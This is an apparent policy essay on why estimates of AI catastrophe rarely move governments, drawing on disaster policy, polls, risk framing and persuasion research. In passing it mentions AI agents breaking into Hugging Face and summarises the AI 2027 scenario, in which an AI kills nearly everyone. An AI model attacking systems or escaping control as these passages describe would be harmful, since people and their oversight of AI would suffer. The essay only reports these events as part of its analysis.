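Testing AI models for dangerous abilities is like flood control in that it benefits everyone but pays no one directly. A government might earn some thanks for compensating the victims of an AI cyberattack, but extinction would leave no one to compensate or to vote. If voters treat AI risks as they treat floods, rewarding compensation more than prevention, politicians have the least to gain from preventing extinction.

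### Waiting for a window

Even politicians who want to prevent a disaster can deal with only a few subjects at a time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used interviews with people in and around the US federal government to study how politicians choose those subjects. He described separate "streams" of problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens and a large change becomes possible. The window soon closes, so specialists who start drafting only after it opens are often too late.

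In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined the accidents and disasters that can open such windows. He called them focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

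Birkland also found that a disaster changes policy less when no organised group has a proposal ready. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to press for safer buildings, but no comparable group lobbied after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a poor focusing event because the catastrophe has not happened and has no victims. The estimate could still help people prepare proposals before an accident. But Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law passes than before, because we can always say afterwards that the policy window must have been open. To test the account, we would have to say in advance which of its conditions for change are missing.

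### What officials do with a finding

Officials who look at evidence may still misread it. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The participants estimated how well a development programme worked, saw research results, and then estimated again. They revised their estimates more after better-than-expected results than after worse-than-expected ones, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

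Suppose an official puts the risk from AI at 2% and then reads two equally good reports, one putting it at 1% and the other at 3%. She should end up about where she started. If she responds more to good news, she will end up lower. This goes some way beyond the experiments, in which the good news concerned a programme's benefits rather than the size of a danger. The same habit could make officials overrate safeguards.

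Governments may believe a finding and still not use it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to the way they wrote to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a weak predictor of which changes they adopted.

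Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the letter. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to existing communications and 12% of the changes that required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. Sending an improved version of a regular letter takes little effort, but someone has to decide to start sending a new one.

AI regulation is very different from reminder letters, and powerful people may object to it. But an estimate of AI catastrophe has the same practical difficulty as a new letter, because few government procedures have a place for it. An official might believe the estimate but have no form on which to record it.

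### The reactor study that lost its standing

In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, directed by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. They concluded that a meltdown would most likely start with something minor, such as a small leak that operators then made worse. The Commission's rules, however, concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe.

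The regulator, the industry and the public all had the study. Supporters of nuclear power reassured people by quoting its summary, which compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. Critics attacked the figures, and the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the group reported that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, but recommended that regulators use the team's methods more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

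About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that, based on the study, such an accident should have been expected, because American reactors had by then run for a combined 400 years or more. The study's figures did make the leak through the valve likely, but they put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation, or only about 2% over 400 years.

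After the accident, the study's reputation recovered. Investigators recommended its methods, and regulators gradually made them a normal part of their work.

The US nuclear regulator delayed partly because it had built its rules around a different accident, and changing them would have meant a lot of work for the whole industry. The dispute over the headline figure also drew attention away from the ranking of accidents, which was more reliable than the figure. Low salience explains little of the delay, because Americans argued about nuclear safety throughout the 1970s.

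The same could happen with AI. Someone who distrusts the probabilities in the Delphi study can still take its ranking of risks seriously. The study's experts put weapons and cyberattacks near the top a few months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A wave of 15.7 metres

Far fewer people knew the estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake specialists judged that a large earthquake of the kind that causes tsunamis could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. It put the chance of one somewhere along the trench within 30 years at about 20%. In 2008 a subsidiary of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that such an earthquake could cause a tsunami reaching 15.7 metres above sea level at the site. The ground around the four oldest reactors was at 10 metres, and TEPCO had previously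 assumed a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres.

That June, engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the method, and the company built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 15 metres and knocked out most of its power, and three reactors melted down.

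Muto had considered the wave and discussed it in meetings. Specialists disagreed about whether an earthquake capable of causing it could happen off Fukushima, and a sea wall would have taken years and cost tens of billions of yen. TEPCO was also losing money because an earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest plant. The regulator put little pressure on TEPCO. In 2002 it asked the company to model an earthquake off Fukushima, but dropped the request when TEPCO objected.

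Japanese courts later acquitted Muto of criminal negligence, a decision that became final in 2025. The judges did not think the estimate was reliable enough to make him see a wave that high as a realistic possibility.

Those doubts were a reason to ask for a study, but a weaker reason to do nothing until it was finished. Watertight doors and a spare generator on higher ground would have cost much less than a wall. Further south, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. The work was almost finished when the tsunami hit, and the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor. Raising that wall was a much smaller job than protecting Fukushima, but the estimate Tokai's owner had was also public.

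### Washington in 2026

In 2026, American officials had both public estimates and visible accidents to consider, but the country had no regulator for AI models like the one for nuclear reactors. Early in the summer, after alarm over one model's cyber abilities, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz describe it as "full of loopholes". Taking part is voluntary, and the review does not cover open-source models, which companies or terrorists can adapt.

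In September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he worried about the United States failing to win at AI. Days later he called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If he means this, he is holding back because he rejects the warning and sees losing to China as the greater danger, not because the risk lacks salience.

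His view also deters officials who disagree with him from acting. Michael Garcia, who worked at the federal cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that officials were afraid of "getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible policies, which were then changed or dropped. An official who believes a 10% estimate of catastrophe may wait because she expects the White House to overrule her.

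Later in September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI. According to AP, it leaves room for future regulation but mostly consists of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Its speed fits Birkland's account, since the accord came within weeks of Coxon's resignation and about two months after the companies disclosed the break-ins. It also let the signatories be seen to act without taking on a legal duty.

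Congress had many proposals but no agreement. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for AI safety legislation before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill before then would be "impossible", though he was still trying to pass a narrow one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-regulate", and Roll Call found that Republican senators had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week.

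In Kingdon's terms, Congress had noticed the problem but had neither an agreed proposal nor favourable politics. It also had no single committee in charge of AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that even after the elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

The main proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of them, including the FRONTIER Act, which has support but is also the most sharply disputed.

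| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Crowell & Moring |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order it | Crowell & Moring |
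| Federal testing programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Roll Call |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | Crowell & Moring |

The original FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which turned some safety advocates and Democrats against it. By November, Lori Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and Jay Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. In early December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

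### What the polls asked

Polls gave politicians little reason to think voters were unconcerned, though the level of concern depended on the question. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

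The two results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be somewhat concerned that AI could cause it without calling the risk high. Other pollsters asked about different outcomes or offered different answer choices, in surveys reported by The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* and Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023).

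| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% believed it could | Reason |
| Fox News, March 2026 | AI eventually taking control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned | Fox News |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | The risk of AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
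| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

The October poll is more useful for comparing dangers, because respondents were asked about all of them in the same way. Of those polled, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for AI eliminating many jobs. The Hugging Face attack had given people an example of hacking to remember, so availability may account for part of the gap. But it is reasonable to think hacking more likely than extinction, since it had already happened. Respondents also weren't asked which danger would be worse or which the government should deal with first.

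People also worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm on their own, by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac University Poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found this, and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The 61% from 2023 can't be compared with a figure from 2026 to show a trend, because the questions are different. Pew Research Center, however, has asked the same question every year. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Pew conducted the June poll before the July disclosures and asked about daily life rather than catastrophe.

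Overall concern in the Pew survey has held steady since 2023, but it has risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds a similar split on extinction itself. Over the same period, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Trump's earlier support for the industry might explain the Pew result, but his dismissals in September can't, because they came after the survey.

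Support for action is broader than fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

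Such support also existed three years earlier. Reason reported that almost 70% of respondents in April 2023 backed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but no pause followed. Public approval was not enough to make Congress act. Voters can easily tell a pollster that they agree with a policy, but a politician needs to know whether they would change their votes over it.

### An election about data centres

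An exit poll from the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, does not show how many voters fear an AI catastrophe. Crowell & Moring notes that 56% of voters in the poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a voter angry about a noisy data center would give the same answer as one afraid of extinction.

Other evidence suggests that the data centres themselves mattered more. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed having one built in their community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), which reports the survey, argues that Republicans' ties to the industry may have lost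 them votes. Opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology, but this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Another exit-poll report by CBS News (2026) attributes the election result largely to the economy and disapproval of Trump.

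A new member of Congress could reasonably conclude that opposing a local data centre wins votes, but she has much less evidence that preventing a catastrophe does. The research on disaster spending would lead us to expect roughly this, since people notice how a data centre affects their own road and water supply, while the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is spread across everyone.

### What has become law

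By early December 2026, public concern about AI catastrophe had not led to a binding federal law on the safety of the most capable models. The executive order's review and the September accord are both voluntary.

States have done more, but their main laws on catastrophic risk predate the alarm of 2026. California's law, from September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025. A policy director quoted by AP said several states had since begun "aggressively passing laws" on AI, which she thought would put pressure on Congress.

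Public anger quickly produced binding rules on data centres. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting them, including an outright ban on construction in Ohio. The proposals were simple and ready to vote on, and ballot measures let voters act without waiting for a legislature. There is no equivalent process at the federal level.

The new Congress will be friendlier to AI regulation than the old one, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats will have 56. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. In the October poll, only 24% of Republican voters saw a high risk of extinction, while a majority saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. A bill presented as protection against hacking might win Republican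 votes in Congress sooner than one presented as protection against extinction, even if both required the same safety tests.

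## Changing the message: other numbers, stories and fear

Advocates can present an AI bill as protection against hacking instead of extinction without changing the policy. They can also change how they communicate estimates of catastrophe, by restating the number, telling a story or trying to frighten their audience. Psychologists have tested all three approaches on dangers such as floods, car accidents and disease, and since 2024 a few researchers have run experiments with messages about AI.

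### The same risk over a longer period

Drivers might wear seat belts more often, Slovic and colleagues suggested in 1978, if they thought about a lifetime of driving instead of a single trip. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a press article about Paul Slovic's work, gives the chance of dying on any one car trip as about 1 in 4 million. But people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about 1 in 140 die in a car accident. One in three suffer an injury that disables them for at least a day. (The figures don't quite fit together, since 50,000 trips at 1 in 4 million each would come to about 1 in 80.)

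Slovic and Norman Schwalm later made advertisements about the lifetime risk and showed them to several hundred volunteers, who then filled in questionnaires. The questionnaires couldn't measure whether the volunteers wore seat belts afterwards.

Researchers have since tested the idea on floods. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99^30). In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006), Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found that people given the risk for a longer period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people given the risk for one year.

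Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, studied insurance decisions with real money at stake. People were more willing to insure when the stated chance of a loss covered a longer period. The effect was just as large when they decided repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. This is encouraging because a few rounds without a loss can lead people to disregard odds they know.

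An estimate of AI catastrophe can grow or shrink in the same way. The table restates a 10% ten-year chance, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.05% |
| Four years, one presidential term | 4.1% |
| Ten years | 10% |
| Thirty years | 27% |
| Eighty years, roughly the lifetime of a child born now | 57% |

People can quote the 57% in the last row to alarm others, or "about 1% a year" to reassure them, but both figures are less trustworthy than the 26% for the house. A river can flood in any year, and hydrologists have records of earlier floods. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. If most of the danger comes in the few years when companies first build superintelligence, the chance over 80 years may be barely above 10%, so a campaigner who quotes 57% is making a new forecast and wrongly attributing it to Hubinger. The 1% is doubtful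 too, because Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk, so the first year is probably safer than the tenth.

A fair comparison also has to count the risk, and the time or money spent reducing it, over the same period. If buckling a seat belt takes five seconds, doing it 50,000 times takes 69 hours, which is still little time to spend for protection against a 1 in 140 chance of death. An advocate who compares the thirty-year risk of AI catastrophe with one year's cost of a safety programme makes the programme look about 26 times as cost-effective as it is.

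People also respond differently to percentages and counts. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with only 21% when told that the patient had a 20% chance of doing so. The count may have made them picture the violent patients. There is no comparable group to count for AI catastrophe. A 10% risk could be described as "ten of every 100 planets like ours", but that would suggest we have records from other planets.

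### What people remember the next day

Officials often hear an estimate long before they have to make a decision. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, tested how much influence statistics and stories still have after a day. They asked 985 people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product was positive. For one product, people first read a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which gave a single review and a few sentences about the customer's experience, such as being served stale fish by a rude waiter. For a third, they read nothing. The next day they guessed again without seeing the information.

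| | Shift in belief at once | Shift a day later | Share of the shift remaining | People who recalled what they had read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 68% | 61% |

The last column counts people who remembered both the type of information they had read (a story or a statistic) and whether it was favourable. Only 7% could give the statistic itself.

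Graeber and colleagues think that people forget a statistic mainly because they confuse it with other information, whereas the details of a story set it apart. Several of their other experiments fit this explanation. Imagining a typical review while reading a statistic did not increase its influence at first, but did the next day. The advantage of stories grew when people had to keep track of more products, and stories that resembled one another had less lasting influence. Strong feeling seems to matter less, since people still recalled 49% of the stories with neutral content, a far higher share than of the statistics.

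If AI estimates fade like this, a "10%" that a minister hears on Monday may have little influence by Tuesday. In a policy brief, also called *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2023), the same researchers advise giving people statistics shortly before they act and stories when there will be a delay. A number could therefore work well in a note on the morning of a vote but badly in a speech six months earlier. Stories about AI catastrophe might lose some of their advantage over statistics, because many resemble the same few films.

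The experiment used restaurant reviews, a very different subject from human extinction, and covered only one day. Its result is also awkward for anyone who wants to inform people, because participants ended up relying more on a story from one review than on a statistic summarizing several, which was usually the stronger evidence.

### Do stories persuade better than statistics?

People may remember a story for longer than a statistic without finding it more convincing at first. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments that compared statistics with stories. Statistics had more influence on people's beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what they intended to do.

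In a later meta-analysis, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), Freling, Yang and colleagues found that whether stories or statistics have more influence depends on how emotionally involved people are. Stories had more influence when the subject was a severe threat, a matter of health, or something that affected the reader personally, and statistics had more influence otherwise.

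An AI catastrophe is a severe threat that would affect every reader, so these results favour stories. But an engineer who considers her next release routine may not be emotionally involved, and she might respond better to a statistic. These results are also consistent with the evidence that vividness has only a modest effect on attitudes, because a dull story can be less vivid than a statistic presented with a striking photograph.

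### Two stories with large audiences

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research. In one ending, the company keeps racing China and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people survive, though a small group holds a lot of power. Newspapers and podcasts discussed the scenario widely, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

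That shows that the scenario reached people, including one with great authority, but not that it changed what any of them did. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing its readers with similar people who read something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue without testing it that the scenario won media attention but failed to move the public because people have a poor intuition for exponential growth and so found the story unrealistic.

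They are more positive about *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, which they consider a success with both the public and policymakers. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983. President Ronald Reagan, who saw it early, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a class of nuclear missiles.

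Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, surveyed Americans around the film's broadcast and found that their views on nuclear policy hardly changed. Many already feared nuclear war, so they may have learned little from the film.

If the film mattered, it may have done so by influencing Reagan rather than its 100 million viewers as a whole. The evidence for that is also thin, because Reagan had already disliked nuclear weapons for years. Other frightening events that autumn and later changes in the Soviet leadership could also explain the treaty. If Vance one day supported a strict AI law, it would be just as hard to tell whether a story had influenced him. An opinion poll can't detect a story's influence on one powerful person, and his own account of what persuaded him might be mistaken.

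Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the film could work because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. In their view, stories about AI takeover do not work because people have no such memories to connect them to. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the film did work.

### The cost of adding detail

Every event added to a scenario like *AI 2027* can only make the whole scenario less likely, yet people often find a longer story more believable. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

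Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982, they asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. Their average was 0.47%, even though any future with both events also includes the break in relations. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

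Someone who finishes *AI 2027* more worried may have made the same mistake. A defender of the scenario can reply that it is only an example. Suppose there are 100 routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.1%, and no two can happen together. The total probability is 10%, and describing one route in detail doesn't lower it. Details also let critics say where they disagree. Eric Xing could object to particular steps in engineering a virus, which he couldn't have done if given only a figure of 10%.

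This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but readers can still misjudge how likely they are. Even the professional forecasters gave the more detailed story the higher probability. A writer could reduce the problem by stating the scenario's probability and by describing other routes to catastrophe and some futures that go well. *AI 2027* does a little of this with its second ending, which shows that the first is not inevitable.

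### Fear, and something to do about it

Health campaigns often use frightening messages, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Psychologists call these fear appeals. *Putting the Fear Back Into Fear Appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, gives the best-known account of when they work.

On her account, people who receive a warning first judge how serious the harm is and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they become afraid and consider what they can do. What they do then depends on efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that they can carry it out. A smoker who thinks that quitting would protect her and that she can manage it will try to quit. If she thinks she can't quit, she will try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that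 the doctors exaggerate.

Warnings of human extinction from AI describe a threat about as large as any could be, but most people who hear them have no obvious way to reduce it. According to the theory, making these warnings more frightening could therefore lead more people to dismiss them.

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder or neutral messages. They worked better when they included advice on how to respond, and when they recommended a single action rather than a repeated one. Even messages without advice had some positive effect, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

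Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used stricter criteria in *Threatening Communication*, considering only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Very few qualified, and in those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. This fits Witte's theory better, but there were too few experiments to settle the matter.

Most of the research concerns health, where people can protect themselves by taking a test or a vaccine. People can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe in this way. For a member of the public, the closest equivalent is a one-time act such as phoning a senator. For an engineer or an official, the message could name a specific test to run or a clause to support. Campaigners may not be able to honestly promise that any of these actions will work.

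### Experiments with messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the largest experiments on AI warnings, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the three experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

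The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the next experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still distract governments and funders even if it doesn't distract individuals.

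People rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but, surprisingly, expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. Because the scale stopped at ten, people may have had no room to rate an existential catastrophe above a serious harm. The result also fits evidence that people's reactions don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

Reading for longer can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. Afterwards, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their fear of losing control of AI did not clearly change. The question about society was the same before and after, but the questions about testing differed, which may explain some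 of the drop in confidence. In other groups, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions. What a text reports about AI seems to matter more than whether it describes a model as thinking.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. On average, messages about jobs ranked first, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

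This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how many people each one persuades, so even the top message might persuade few. With only three messages per theme, wording also matters a great deal, and one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme. The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not measure whether anyone did. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on such subjects. They ran the test nine months before the break-ins of July 2026.

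Their explanation is weaker than their ranking. They suggest that people reminded of death defend their existing views and push the subject away, as terror management theory holds. But *Many Labs 4* (2022), a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic finding behind that theory. A simpler possibility is that people have encountered unemployment and worried about children, but have never encountered extinction. One drawback of focusing on jobs is that people in focus groups cared about them but seldom connected them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

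### An evening at Harvard

The largest change was in a much smaller study. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, both raising objections and drawing out his arguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

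The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change because people could only choose between broad ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Those who had heard least about the subject changed their answers the most.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
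|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them, while the experts had already heard them and made up their minds. Or Kestin's counterarguments may have meant more to the experts. Only ten experts took part, two of whom moved, and a sample that small can't show which explanation is right.

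There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour with a different speaker, or after answering the same questions twice. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. They did not question anyone again a week later, so if the effect of an argument fades as quickly as the effect of a statistic, most of the change could have disappeared within days.

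### Changing minds and getting people to act

All these studies of AI warnings measure what people think or prefer. An official who becomes more worried may still vote as before, so we need to know whether messages that change opinions also change decisions.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults, though not on AI risk. Chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in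 the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

In the second experiment, giving people facts about the subject changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how and when they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already did.

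With only eight or 15 versions to compare, a moderate link between attitudes and signing could have been missed, and signing takes very little effort. Still, the difference between the two audiences is relevant to AI. Someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and carries on as before resembles the supporter who hasn't signed. A date, a form and the name of a person to send it to may be more useful to her than another warning. The newcomers at Harvard were more like the unconvinced, and what changed their estimates might not lead her to act.

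A better experiment would take people in a position to act and randomly give each one an estimate, a story, or a warning with a specific recommendation. A month later, it would count how many had run the test or supported the clause.

### When making a danger vivid becomes manipulation

A message may work and still be wrong to use. Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), treats an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The philosopher Robert Noggle instead argues, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or feelings that fall short of what the manipulator himself thinks appropriate.

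The two accounts can differ on a film that shows the victims of a nuclear war. If it leaves viewers too shaken to think, Sunstein has reason to object, even if every scene is accurate. Noggle would not object as long as the film-makers believed that nuclear war deserves that much horror. Noggle's test is more useful for a danger that people tend to feel too little about, because it allows a campaigner to raise their feeling towards the level she thinks is right. But the test also doesn't count sincere people as manipulators when they are badly mistaken. A speaker who believes that doom is nearly certain doesn't manipulate his listeners by making them as frightened as he is, though he may still mislead them.

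A campaigner who herself thinks the probability of catastrophe is 10% has less freedom. If she tells a gripping story of extinction and mentions the 10% at the end, she can expect her listeners to remember the story and forget the number. If they come away thinking that catastrophe is more likely than not, and she foresaw this and wanted it, she has manipulated them without saying anything false. She could avoid this by repeating the number when they have to decide and checking what they believe a week later.

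Appeals to hope can also mislead. Fear appeals work better when people think they can do something, so a campaigner has a motive to exaggerate what a signature will achieve. If she tells people that a petition will save humanity, but thinks it has a small chance of helping a bill through committee, her appeal also fails Noggle's test.

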